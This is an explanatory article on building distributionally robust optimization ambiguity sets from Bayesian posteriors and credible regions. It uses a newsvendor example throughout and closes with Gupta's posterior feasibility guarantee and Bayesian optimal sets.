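# Ambiguity sets built from Bayesian posteriors in distributionally robust optimization

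## What are ambiguity sets, posteriors and credible regions?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the probabilities are uncertain. The analyst gathers the probability distributions that could plausibly describe the situation into an ambiguity set, finds each decision's highest expected cost under any distribution in the set, and chooses the decision for which that cost is lowest. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of inventory. Most ambiguity sets come from classical, or frequentist, statistics. Others come from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with probabilities over candidate models and revises them as data arrive. The Bayesian sets raise the questions of whether they give the same protection at a lower cost and what happens if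 the true model is not among the candidates.

### The newsvendor's problem

Scarf studied the newsvendor, who must order stock before learning the day's demand. Suppose she buys newspapers at 5 and sells them at 10, unsold papers are worthless, and demand is either 10 (quiet day) or 20 (busy day). If she orders $x$ and demand is $\xi$, her cost is $G(x,\xi) = 5x - 10\min(x,\xi)$, where a negative cost is a profit. An order of 10 earns 50 every day. An order of 20 earns 100 on a busy day and nothing on a quiet one. On average, no order in between earns more than the better of these two.

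If she knew the distribution $Q$ of demand, she would solve what Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write as

$$\min_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[G(x,\xi)].$$

If busy days have probability $q$, the large order earns $100q$ on average, so she should place it whenever $q$ exceeds one half. She does not know $q$, but she has $N$ past observations. The obvious approach is to treat the observed frequencies as the true distribution, which is called sample average approximation.

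This makes her too optimistic. Suppose the true $q$ is one half, so that either order earns 50 on average, and she has four days of data. If two or fewer were busy, she expects 50. If three were busy, which happens in 4 samples out of 16, she orders 20 and expects 75. If all four were busy, which happens in 1 sample out of 16, she expects 100. Averaged over all samples, she expects about 59, but her true average profit is 50. The errors in her estimate of $q$ do not cancel, because the estimate changes the profit she expects only when it is too high.

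The same thing happens in general. Write $c(x,P)$ for the expected cost of $x$ under the true distribution $P$, and $P_N$ for the observed frequencies. For any one fixed decision the observed average cost is right on average, but the minimum over decisions is not:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_x c(x,P_N)\Big] \;\le\; \min_x \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,P_N)\big] \;=\; \min_x c(x,P).$$

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias, usually called the optimizer's curse, from this inequality (a case of Jensen's) and links it to overfitting in machine learning. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) uses the term out-of-sample disappointment for the probability that the true cost exceeds the predicted one, and gives the sample average as an example of a predictor that fails to keep this probability small. In the newsvendor example above, the probability is 5 in 16. Fitting a smooth curve to the data does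 not generally fix the problem, because the curve also reflects random variation in the sample.

DRO replaces the single estimated distribution with a set $\mathfrak{M}$ of distributions:

$$\min_{x} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathfrak{M}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[G(x,\xi)].$$

The inner supremum is the worst expected cost of $x$ over the set. Suppose the newsvendor saw three busy days in four and admits every $q$ within 0.3 of the observed 0.75, up to the limit of 1. The worst case for an order of 20 is $q = 0.45$, where it earns 45 on average, so she orders 10. With a margin of 0.2, the worst case would be 55 and she would order 20.

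*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) explains how the ambiguity set gives this protection. If the true distribution lies in $\mathfrak{M}$, the true expected cost of the chosen decision cannot exceed the worst expected cost over $\mathfrak{M}$. So if the procedure for building the set produces one that contains the true distribution in 95% of samples, the worst expected cost is an upper bound on the true expected cost in at least 95% of samples.

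A larger ambiguity set is more likely to contain the true distribution, but it leads to more cautious decisions. If $q$ is really 0.7, the cautious newsvendor earns 50 a day when she could have earned 70. In the extreme case, the set contains every distribution on the possible demands, and she orders 10 whatever the data. Vishal Gupta measured this trade-off in a simulated portfolio problem in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. He took 72 months of returns on 12 industry portfolios as the true distribution and drew samples from it 1,000 times. For each sample, he sought the highest expected return while limiting the average loss in the worst tenth of months to 3%. Portfolios built on the sample average broke the limit about half the time, even with very large samples. Sets large enough to reliably contain the true distribution kept the risk below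 3% but were very conservative. With around 250 observations, the only portfolio the method could certify for some samples was one with nothing invested.

### The usual frequentist sets

One common choice is a ball around the observed frequencies, with distance measured by a φ-divergence. For outcomes with observed frequencies $\hat p_i$ and candidate probabilities $q_i$, the divergence is $\sum_i \hat p_i\, \phi(q_i/\hat p_i)$, where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. The radius of the ball is the largest divergence that the analyst allows. Choosing $\phi(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the χ²-divergence, and choosing $\phi(t) = t\ln t - t + 1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

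$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{\hat p_i}.$$

The usual radius, which Gupta credits to Ben-Tal and colleagues, is $\phi''(1)\,\chi^2_{d-1,1-\varepsilon}/(2N)$. Here $d$ is the number of possible outcomes and $\chi^2_{d-1,1-\varepsilon}$ is the $1-\varepsilon$ quantile of a chi-square variable with $d-1$ degrees of freedom. When $N$ is large, a ball of this radius contains the true distribution with probability close to $1-\varepsilon$. The radius grows with $d$. For the KL divergence, $N = 100$ observations and $\varepsilon = 10\%$, it is about 0.014 with two outcomes and 0.136 with twenty.

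KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. It is infinite when the first distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under the second. Suppose the newsvendor has seen four busy days and no quiet one. If her observed frequencies $\hat P$ are the second argument, every distribution with some chance of a quiet day is infinitely far from them, so no KL ball of finite radius contains such a distribution. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes this shortcoming as well known. Reversing the arguments removes it. A distribution $Q$ with a 10% chance of a quiet day then lies at $D_{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q) = -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$, so a ball of moderate radius contains it. Kuhn and colleagues call the reversed version a likelihood ambiguity set because, when there are finitely many outcomes,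 it consists of the distributions that make the observed data likely enough. Liu and colleagues point out a further difficulty, which is that a φ-divergence ball around the observed frequencies cannot contain a continuous true distribution unless it contains every distribution.

Wasserstein balls use a distance based on how far probability has to move. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand, and the distance is the least effort needed to reshape one pile into the other, where effort is mass times distance moved. Suppose the newsvendor has seen four days, all busy, with demand for 20 papers. Adding a 10% chance of a quiet day, with demand for 10, means moving a tenth of the mass by 10 papers, an effort of 1. A ball of radius 1 around the observed sample therefore includes a distribution with quiet days, even though the newsvendor has never seen one. In *Data-Driven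 Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) centred such balls on the observed sample and showed that, under mild assumptions, the worst-case problem reduces to a finite convex program, often a linear one. They also proved performance guarantees for finite samples.

These balls scale poorly with dimension. When $\xi$ has $d > 2$ components, the radius needed to reliably cover the true distribution shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$. For a vendor with ten products, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. Liu and colleagues add that covering the true distribution is sufficient but not necessary for a valid bound. Much smaller balls can also give valid bounds when the collection of cost functions is not too complex, although the short argument above no longer applies.

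Moment sets, which are older than either kind of ball, contain every distribution that matches a few summary statistics. Scarf's set contained all demand distributions with a given mean and variance, and *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor with Moment Constraints* (2020) notes that Gallego and Moon later gave a simpler proof of his ordering rule. Because the analyst also has to estimate the mean and variance, Delage and Ye let the mean range over an ellipsoid around the sample mean and put an upper bound on the covariance, calibrating both to the sample. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set includes implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. In Scarf's newsvendor problem, the worst-case distribution puts all the probability on two demand levels, and the resulting order does badly under more likely patterns of demand. The decision also generally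 does not approach the best one as data accumulate, whereas with suitably shrinking balls it often does.

For all these faults, *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still takes Wasserstein, φ-divergence and moment sets as its standard building blocks.

### From prior to posterior

A Bayesian analyst begins with a model family, a collection of distributions $P_\theta$ indexed by a parameter $\theta$ in some set $\Theta$. For the newsvendor, $\theta$ could simply be the probability of a busy day. The prior $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over the parameter that expresses what she believes before seeing the data, and the prior support is the smallest closed set of parameter values to which it gives probability one. The likelihood $f(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N\,|\,\theta)$ is the probability, or density, of the observed data if $\theta$ were the true parameter.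 Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(\theta\,|\,\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N) = \frac{f(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N\,|\,\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int_\Theta f(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N\,|\,\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

For independent observations, the likelihood is the product of the $f(\xi_i\,|\,\theta)$. The posterior shifts weight toward parameters that make the data probable, but a value outside the prior's support stays outside the posterior's support, whatever the data.

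KL divergence determines how fast the weight moves. With independent observations, the divergence of the truth from a model is the average amount per observation by which the model's log-likelihood falls below that of the truth. If half of all days are busy, the log-likelihood of a model that puts the share at three quarters falls behind by about 0.144 a day on average. After fifty days, the true model's likelihood will typically be around 1,300 times higher, enough to outweigh any prior preference that was not extreme.

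### The Dirichlet model

Much of the work on Bayesian ambiguity sets uses one convenient case. Suppose $\xi$ can take only $d$ known values $a_1,\dots,a_d$, and let $\theta_i$ be the unknown probability of $a_i$. The model family is then every distribution on these values. The Dirichlet prior has a density proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d} \theta_i^{\tau'_i - 1},$$

with parameters $\tau'_i > 0$. After $N$ independent observations the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $\tau_i = \tau'_i + n_i$, where $n_i$ counts how often $a_i$ occurred. The prior parameters thus act as pseudocounts, imaginary observations that the analyst adds to the real ones. Setting each of them to 1 makes the prior uniform.

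Write $\tau_0 = \sum_i \tau_i$, the total of real and imaginary observations. The posterior mean $\mu_N$ and covariance $\Sigma_N$ are

$$\mu_{N,i} = \frac{\tau_i}{\tau_0}, \qquad \Sigma_N = \frac{1}{\tau_0+1}\Big(\mathrm{diag}(\mu_N) - \mu_N\mu_N^{\top}\Big).$$

The spread of the posterior therefore shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{N}$. The covariance matrix is singular because the probabilities must sum to one.

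If the newsvendor starts with a uniform prior and sees four busy days, her posterior parameters are 1 for quiet and 5 for busy. Her estimated probability of a quiet day is then one sixth, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, whereas the raw frequencies would put it at zero. If she had started with 30 pseudocounts on each outcome, the same four days would have moved her estimated probability of a busy day only from 0.5 to 0.53.

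### Credible and confidence regions

A credible region is a set of parameter values that contains a stated share of the posterior probability, say 95%. For the newsvendor with four busy days and a uniform prior, the posterior probability that $q$, the chance of a busy day, lies below some value $t$ is $t^5$. The interval from 0.549 to 1 is therefore a 95% credible region for $q$.

A 95% confidence region, by contrast, comes from a rule for turning data into a set that contains the true parameter in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever that parameter is. The standard one-sided rule excludes any $q$ for which the probability of at least as many busy days as were observed is below 5%. Four busy days in a row have probability $q^4$, which is below 5% when $q$ is under 0.473, so the confidence region runs from 0.473 to 1.

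The two regions differ, and neither exactly meets the other's 95% requirement. Suppose the true $q$ is 0.52. Four busy days then occur in about 7% of samples, and the credible region misses the true $q$ in each of them, so it covers this $q$ less than 95% of the time. Its coverage is 95% only on average over values of $q$ drawn from the prior. After four busy days, the confidence region contains 97.6% of the posterior probability, more than the 95% required of a credible region.

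Gupta explains the contrast between frequentist and Bayesian guarantees with an inventory manager who stocks many similar products, each with its own unknown demand parameter. For each product, she uses the sales record to build an ambiguity set and choose a stock level that should satisfy a limit on stockouts. Products with the same true parameter will have different sales records by chance, and a frequentist guarantee at level $\varepsilon$ means that she violates the limit on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of them. The Bayesian guarantee instead bounds the share of violations among products with the same sales record, whose true parameters vary. A credible region is enough to secure the Bayesian guarantee, though for many kinds of constraint a smaller set will do.

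Few products in a real warehouse would share exactly the same parameter or sales record, and Gupta concedes that this limits the relevance of both guarantees. Which audit matters more depends on whether the true parameter or the sales record better describes the product's situation. The Bayesian audit also assumes that the manager's prior accurately describes how demand varies from product to product. If it does not, the share of violations among products with the same record can exceed $\varepsilon$, even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly.

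## How is a credible region turned into an ambiguity set?

A credible region contains parameter values, whereas DRO needs a set of probability distributions. Since the model family supplies one distribution for every parameter value, the conversion is direct. The analyst proceeds in five steps:

1. Compute the posterior from the prior and the data, or draw a large sample from it.
2. Choose a centre, such as the posterior mean or the posterior mode (the most probable value), and a shape, such as an interval, an ellipsoid or a box.
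3. Find the smallest radius at which a region with that centre and shape holds a share $1-\alpha$ of the posterior probability. Call this region $\Theta_N$.
4. Replace each $\theta$ in the region with its distribution $P_\theta$. The ambiguity set is $\mathfrak{M} = \{P_\theta : \theta \in \Theta_N\}$.
5. Solve the DRO problem over this set.

### Why the set protects against every constraint

Suppose a decision $x$ must satisfy $g(\theta,x) \le 0$, where $g$ might be the expected cost minus a budget, or the probability of a stockout minus a limit. Call $x$ robustly feasible if it satisfies the constraint for every $\theta$ in $\Theta_N$. Gupta gives the coverage argument, which takes two lines:

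$$\theta \in \Theta_N \;\Rightarrow\; g(\theta,x) \le \sup_{\theta' \in \Theta_N} g(\theta',x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every robustly feasible } x,$$

$$\Pr\big(g(\theta,x) \le 0 \text{ for every robustly feasible } x \,\big|\, \text{data}\big) \;\ge\; \Pr(\theta \in \Theta_N \,|\, \text{data}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

The argument holds however $g$ depends on $\theta$, and it covers all constraints and all robustly feasible decisions simultaneously. If $g$ is the expected cost minus its worst case over the set, then the worst case bounds the true expected cost from above with posterior probability at least $1-\alpha$.

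### Exact intervals from a conjugate posterior

Suppose the newsvendor started with a uniform prior and has now seen 20 days, 14 of them busy. Her posterior for $q$, the chance of a busy day, is Beta(15,7), which is a Dirichlet distribution with two outcomes. Its density is proportional to $q^{14}(1-q)^6$ and its mean is $15/22 \approx 0.68$. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves the 95% credible interval from 0.478 to 0.854.

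An order of 20 earns $100q$ on average, so its lowest average profit over the interval is 47.8, less than the 50 that an order of 10 always earns. She therefore orders 10, although an order of 20 would earn 68 on average at the posterior mean.

The shape of the region can reverse this decision. If she cuts all 5% from the lower end, the interval runs from 0.513 to 1. The worst-case profit from ordering 20 is then 51.3, so she orders 20. Both intervals hold 95% of the posterior, and the coverage argument applies to both. The one-sided interval suits her because only low values of $q$ reduce her profit. If she also had to limit how often she turns customers away, this interval would require her to plan for every day being busy.

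The two-sided interval gives her more protection than she asked for. Values above 0.854, which have a posterior probability of 2.5%, do not hurt an order of 20, so the bound of 47.8 holds with posterior probability 97.5%. Because of this slack, a smaller set can be enough for some kinds of constraint.

### The normal approximation

Few posteriors have quantiles that an analyst can look up. A common alternative is to approximate the posterior by a normal distribution, which the Bernstein–von Mises theorem justifies for large samples when the true parameter lies in the interior of the parameter space and the prior is positive and continuous around it. Chen, Ma and Ji (2023), in *Data-driven Approximation of Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints using Bayesian Credible Intervals*, expand the logarithm of the posterior density around the mode $\hat\theta$. The slope there is zero, so the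 first term that matters is the curvature:

$$\log p(\theta\,|\,\text{data}) \approx \log p(\hat\theta\,|\,\text{data}) - \tfrac12 (\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top} I(\hat\theta)\,(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

The matrix $I(\hat\theta)$, the observed information, is the negative second derivative of the log posterior at the mode. The approximating normal distribution has mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $I(\hat\theta)^{-1}$, and the region is the ellipsoid

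$$\Theta_N = \big\{\theta : (\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top} I(\hat\theta)\,(\theta-\hat\theta) \le \rho^2\big\},$$

where $\rho$ is the radius in standardized units, that is, in posterior standard deviations.

For the newsvendor's 14 busy days in 20, the mode is 0.7 and the observed information is $14/0.7^2 + 6/0.3^2 \approx 95.2$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.102. The interval $0.7 \pm 1.96 \times 0.102$ runs from 0.499 to 0.901. It contains 95.8% of the exact posterior probability, with 3.9% below it and 0.3% above. The newsvendor is concerned about low values of $q$, so the interval's lower limit is too optimistic.

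The approximation fails for her earlier sample of four busy days and no quiet one. The posterior density is highest at $q = 1$, the edge of the parameter space, where its slope is not zero. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and an interval from 0.02 to 1, while the exact one-sided interval runs from 0.549 to 1.

An ellipsoid makes the worst-case problem easy when the possible outcomes are finite in number, because the expected cost is then linear in $\theta$. Let $c_x$ be the vector of costs of decision $x$ under the possible outcomes. Then

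$$\sup_{\theta \in \Theta_N} c_x^{\top}\theta = c_x^{\top}\hat\theta + \rho\,\sqrt{c_x^{\top} I(\hat\theta)^{-1} c_x}.$$

The worst case is the estimated cost plus $\rho$ posterior standard deviations of that cost. If the ellipsoid extends beyond the valid probabilities, this formula gives an upper bound, and the exact worst case can be found by solving a standard conic program. In other model families the expected cost may not be concave in $\theta$, and finding the worst parameter can then be hard.

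### A radius from posterior samples

When the posterior has no convenient formula, as Gupta notes for mixtures of known distributions, the analyst can sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo methods. She chooses a centre and a measure of distance, then computes the distance of each draw from the centre. For a 95% credible region, the radius is the 95th percentile of these distances. With 10,000 independent draws, the share of the posterior inside the region has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Markov chain draws are usually correlated, so the same precision requires more draws.

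This method works with skewed posteriors and any distance that the analyst can compute, including the KL divergence between $P_\theta$ and the distribution at the centre. It does not make the worst-case problem easier, because the optimization still has to search the whole region. Searching only the sampled points would miss worse parameters between them.

### Why the radius grows with the number of parameters

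In one dimension, 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. With several parameters, the same radius holds much less. In standardized units the posterior is a set of $n$ independent standard normal errors $u_1,\dots,u_n$, and the squared distance from the centre is $u_1^2 + \dots + u_n^2$. This sum has a chi-square distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. Each error adds 1 to it on average, so the typical distance from the centre grows roughly like $\sqrt n$. To hold a share $1-\alpha$ of the posterior, the radius must be

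$$\rho = \sqrt{\chi^2_{n,1-\alpha}}.$$

| Free parameters | Posterior share within radius 1.96 | Radius that holds 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 85% | 2.45 |
| 5 | 43% | 3.33 |
| 10 | 5% | 4.28 |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 5.60 |

The radius is also the number of standard deviations that the worst case adds to a decision's estimated cost. With 20 free parameters, the newsvendor would have to add 5.6 standard deviations to the cost of each order, even if the standard deviation did not grow. The usual φ-divergence balls use the same quantile, and Gupta shows that with a lot of data they are credible regions too. Markov decision processes can have very many parameters because they have a separate set of transition probabilities for each state and action.

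A box is an alternative to the ellipsoid. With five independent parameters, a box that extends 2.57 standard deviations in each direction holds 95% of the posterior. When the cost depends on only one parameter, the worst case in the box is 2.57 standard deviations from the centre, compared with 3.33 for the ellipsoid. When the cost depends equally on all five, the worst case is a corner of the box, which is $2.57\sqrt5 \approx 5.7$ standard deviations from the centre.

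### Chance constraints from credible intervals

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with high probability, for example that a portfolio's loss stays below a limit with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues require this for every parameter in a credible region:

$$\inf_{\theta \in \Theta_N} P_\theta\big(h(\xi,x) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

$\varepsilon$ limits the risk from the random outcome $\xi$, and $\alpha$ limits the risk that the true parameter lies outside the region. By the coverage argument, a decision that meets this requirement also meets the true chance constraint with posterior probability at least $1-\alpha$.

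Chance constraints often produce non-convex problems, so Chen and colleagues replace them with a stricter requirement. They build a convex set $\Xi$ of outcomes and require $h(\xi,x) \le 0$ for every $\xi$ in it. For every direction $v$, the largest value of $v^{\top}\xi$ over $\Xi$ must be at least the $1-\varepsilon$ quantile of $v^{\top}\xi$ under every $P_\theta$ in the region. If $h$ is concave in $\xi$, the outcomes that violate the condition by any fixed margin form a convex set that does not touch $\Xi$. A plane therefore separates the two sets, and for the direction $v$ perpendicular to it, every outcome in the violating set has $v^{\top}\xi$ above its quantile. This holds for every margin, so the probability of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$ under every $P_\theta$ in the region.

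Their general formula for the credible region uses the radius $z_{1-\alpha/2}$, which is 1.96 for $\alpha = 5\%$, for any number of parameters, but this radius is correct only for one. They also apply the formula to distributions on a finite list of outcomes. With six outcomes there are five free probabilities, so their nominal 95% region contains about 43% of the posterior probability when the sample is large. Replacing the normal quantile with $\sqrt{\chi^2_{n,1-\alpha}}$, where $n$ is the number of free parameters, fixes the error.

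In other places they use a box and divide $\alpha$ among its sides. If there are $d$ independent components with one parameter each, an interval at level $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/d}$ for each gives a joint region with posterior probability $1-\alpha$. Their normal and gamma examples have two parameters per component, so the one-dimensional radius is again too small. For the Dirichlet posterior they treat the probabilities as independent, although the probabilities must sum to one. This overstates the spread and makes the region conservative. In the newsvendor's sample of 20 days, it gives a standard deviation of 0.187 for $q$, compared with 0.102 from the approximation above. The printed formula for these intervals also divides by the standard deviation where it should multiply.

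The radius is correct in the two simulated applications of Chen and colleagues, which have one parameter per component. One is a portfolio of 20 assets with independent two-valued returns and $\alpha = \varepsilon = 10\%$. With 500 observations, the tenth-percentile return on new data averaged −1.03%, compared with −1.13% for an earlier method by Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus. The other is a bound on the median waiting time of the tenth customer in a queue. With 10,000 observations, the bound averaged 5.35, compared with 7.33 for the Bertsimas method and 10.13 for Kingman's classical formula. Some of this advantage arises because they assume the correct type of distribution for service and arrival times, while Kingman's formula uses only means and variances.

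They also tested the method on 14 large American stocks, with $\varepsilon = 5\%$, and compared the guaranteed return with the fifth percentile of the portfolio's actual return. With 250 days of data, the guaranteed return was 0.0110 too low at $\alpha = 1\%$. It was still 0.0089 too low at $\alpha = 100\%$, where the region shrinks to the posterior mode. Most of the gap therefore came from replacing the chance constraint with a stricter condition rather than from the credible region.

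### Posterior balls over mixture weights

In *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities*, Ma, Chen and Chen (2025) study equilibrium problems, such as one in which several investors' portfolios affect one another. They assume that the data come from a mixture $P_\theta = \sum_j \theta_j Q_j$ with fixed component distributions $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$ and unknown weights $\theta_j$. The components might describe asset returns in different market conditions. The newsvendor's model is a simple case with two components, one in which demand is 10 with certainty and one in which it is 20 with certainty.

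The region is a box around an estimate $\hat\theta$, so that each weight lies within $r$ of its estimated value. The decision-maker first chooses a margin $r^c \ge 0$ that she wants around the true weights, even if she knew them. The radius is then the smallest $r$ for which the box contains the true weights together with this margin, with posterior probability at least $1-\alpha$. Under the normal approximation, Ma and colleagues obtain

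$$\hat r_N = r^c + z_{1-\alpha/(2n)}\,\max_j \sigma_j,$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the posterior standard deviation of weight $j$. The first term covers the chosen margin and the second the distance between the estimate and the true weights. Dividing $\alpha$ among the $n$ weights, a step known as the Bonferroni correction, ensures that all the intervals hold together. As data accumulate, the radius shrinks to $r^c$ rather than to zero.

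Ma and colleagues prove that this radius provides the required coverage, but their claim that it is the smallest such radius is too strong. With two components, an error in one weight determines the error in the other because the weights sum to one. A radius of 1.96 standard deviations is then enough for 95% coverage, whereas the formula gives 2.24.

The worst case over the box has a simple form. Let $c_j$ be a decision's expected cost under component $j$. If $n$ is even and no weight reaches 0 or 1, the worst case is

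$$\sum_j \hat\theta_j c_j + \hat r_N\Big(\sum_{\text{costlier half}} c_j - \sum_{\text{cheaper half}} c_j\Big).$$

It raises the weight of each component in the higher-loss half by $\hat r_N$ and lowers the others by the same amount. Ma and colleagues write the same quantity as a blend of an ordinary average and a conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share of cases.

In practice the components may be unknown and have to be estimated. Ma and colleagues tested this case by fitting mixtures of normal distributions to data generated from three heavy-tailed Student-t distributions. With 500 observations, going from two components to five reduced the error of the fitted distribution from 0.219 to 0.129, while the average width of the band that the ambiguity set spans rose from 0.022 to 0.079. Going from five to ten widened the band to 0.156 but left the error at 0.129. The posterior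 is computed as if the fitted components were exact, so the band reflects only uncertainty about the weights, and every distribution in the set is a mixture of the same components.

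## Can a set smaller than a credible region give the same protection?

A credible region protects all constraints at once, which is more than most decisions need. Gupta (*Management Science*, 2019) shows that a much smaller set can keep each decision safe with the same posterior probability, and calculates how much smaller it can be. The result holds for one constraint at a time, when that constraint is concave in the parameter.

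### The posterior feasibility guarantee

Write $\Theta_N$ for the set of parameters behind an ambiguity set, as before, but drop the requirement that it hold a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the posterior. A decision $x$ is still robustly feasible if $g(\theta,x) \le 0$ for every $\theta$ in $\Theta_N$. Gupta's posterior feasibility guarantee at level $\varepsilon$ is

$$\Pr\big(g(\theta,x) \le 0 \,\big|\, \text{data}\big) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for each robustly feasible } x.$$

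The coverage argument for credible regions puts "for every robustly feasible $x$" inside the probability, whereas here the phrase is outside it. Each decision has at most a 5% chance of violating its constraint, but different decisions may violate their constraints at different parameter values. A newsvendor who places only one order does not need the other orders to be safe too.

Every credible region has the posterior feasibility guarantee, as Ma and colleagues note of their own region, but a set can have the guarantee without being a credible region. Restricting $g$ to functions that are concave in $\theta$ allows smaller sets. For such a function, the parameters that violate the constraint by any fixed margin form a convex set.

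Many common constraints qualify. Suppose there are $d$ possible outcomes $a_1,\dots,a_d$ with unknown probabilities $\theta_i$, and let $c(x,a_i)$ be the cost of decision $x$ under outcome $a_i$.

- The expected cost is $\sum_i \theta_i\, c(x,a_i)$. This is linear in $\theta$ and therefore concave, even if the cost depends on $x$ in a complicated way.
- A chance constraint limits the total probability of the outcomes in which something goes wrong. This is a sum of some of the $\theta_i$, so it is also linear.
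- The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\lambda$, the average cost in the worst share $\lambda$ of cases, is
$$\min_{\beta}\Big\{\beta + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \theta_i \max\big(c(x,a_i)-\beta,\,0\big)\Big\}.$$
For each fixed $\beta$ the expression in braces is linear in $\theta$, and the minimum of linear functions is concave.

The same reasoning applies to the mean absolute deviation from the median, and to mixture models in which $\theta$ holds the weights of known components. It also covers some continuous distributions, such as a normal outcome with unknown mean $m$ and covariance $S$. A limit on the probability that $a^{\top}\xi$ exceeds $b$ then becomes $a^{\top}m + z\sqrt{a^{\top}Sa} \le b$, where $z$ is a normal quantile. If the permitted probability is below one half, $z$ is positive and the constraint is concave in $(m,S)$, because the square root of a linear function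 is concave. A limit on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is generally not concave, though it can sometimes be rewritten as a constraint that is.

An uncertain objective fits the same framework if the analyst adds a variable $t$, requires the expected cost to be at most $t$, and minimizes $t$.

### Why half-spaces are enough

The support function of a set measures how far it extends in each direction $v$:

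$$\delta^*(v) = \sup_{\theta \in \Theta_N} v^{\top}\theta.$$

If $v$ is the vector of costs of a decision, $\delta^*(v)$ is its worst expected cost. Let $V(v)$ be the $1-\varepsilon$ quantile of $v^{\top}\theta$ under the posterior. Gupta's first theorem is that a closed, convex, non-empty set has the posterior feasibility guarantee for every concave $g$ exactly when

$$\delta^*(v) \ge V(v) \quad \text{for every direction } v.$$

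The condition is necessary because $v^{\top}\theta \le t$, with $t$ as the decision, is a permitted constraint. The smallest robustly feasible $t$ is $\delta^*(v)$, so the guarantee requires $v^{\top}\theta \le \delta^*(v)$ with posterior probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This means $\delta^*(v)$ is at least the quantile.

To see that the condition is sufficient, take any concave $g$ and any robustly feasible $x$. For any margin $m > 0$, the parameters with $g(\theta,x) \ge m$ form a convex set that does not touch $\Theta_N$, so a plane separates the two. Let $v$ be perpendicular to this plane and point away from $\Theta_N$. Every parameter in the convex set then satisfies $v^{\top}\theta > \delta^*(v)$, which by the condition has posterior probability at most $\varepsilon$. This bound holds for every $m$, so letting $m$ shrink to zero shows that the posterior probability of any violation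 is also at most $\varepsilon$.

The condition concerns the posterior probability of half-spaces and does not directly constrain the probability inside the set. Suppose two parameters have independent standard normal posteriors. A disc of radius 1.645 around the centre holds only 74% of the probability. But any line tangent to the disc has 95% of the probability on the disc's side, so the disc has the guarantee at $\varepsilon = 5\%$. A 95% credible disc needs a radius of 2.45.

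With 20 parameters, a ball of radius 1.645 holds about two millionths of the posterior probability, yet every half-space that contains the ball holds at least 95%. The true parameter almost certainly lies outside the ball, but a linear constraint fails only if the parameter lies far out in one particular direction.

For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover several constraints at once. Two constraints that fail in opposite directions can each hold with probability 95% while both hold with probability only 90%. To guarantee $m$ constraints jointly, the analyst can build the set at level $\varepsilon/m$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

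### The smallest set for two outcomes

A set is Bayesian optimal if it has the guarantee and lies inside every other convex set that has it. Gupta proves that such a set exists for given data exactly when $V$ is a convex function of $v$. The support function of this set is then $V$.

With two outcomes, $V$ is always convex for $\varepsilon$ below one half. The newsvendor who saw 14 busy days in 20 has the posterior Beta(15,7) for $q$, the probability of a busy day. A constraint can fail only if $q$ is too low or too high, so only two directions matter. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the interval must extend from the 5% quantile or lower to the 95% quantile or higher. The optimal set is therefore the interval from 0.513 to 0.832, which contains 90% of the posterior probability.

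This resolves the conflict between the two credible intervals she considered earlier, which led her to different orders. With the optimal set, her worst-case profit from ordering 20 is 51.3, as it was with the one-sided interval, but she plans for at most 83.2% of days being busy instead of all of them. However, the posterior probability that both statements hold is 90%, whereas a credible region would have kept it at 95%.

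### Why three outcomes may have no smallest set

With three or more outcomes, $V$ need not be convex. Suppose the newsvendor faces three demand levels with unknown probabilities $\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3$. She has a uniform prior and no data, so her posterior is uniform over a triangle. The probability that $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 \le t$ is $t^2/(v_1v_2)$ for $0 < t \le \min(v_1,v_2)$. In that range the quantile is $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)v_1v_2}$, which is not convex in $(v_1,v_2)$.

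Two straight lines each cut a 5% piece off the triangle. One leaves the region where $1.025\,\theta_1 + 0.975\,\theta_2 \le 0.97437$, and the other leaves the region with the two coefficients swapped. Each region holds 95% of the posterior, so each is a credible region and has the guarantee. A Bayesian optimal set would have to lie inside both. Adding the two inequalities shows that every point in the overlap satisfies $\theta_1 + \theta_2 \le 0.97437$. The posterior probability of this inequality is $0.97437^2$, or about 94.94%. This is less than 95%, so the overlap lacks the guarantee and no smallest set exists.

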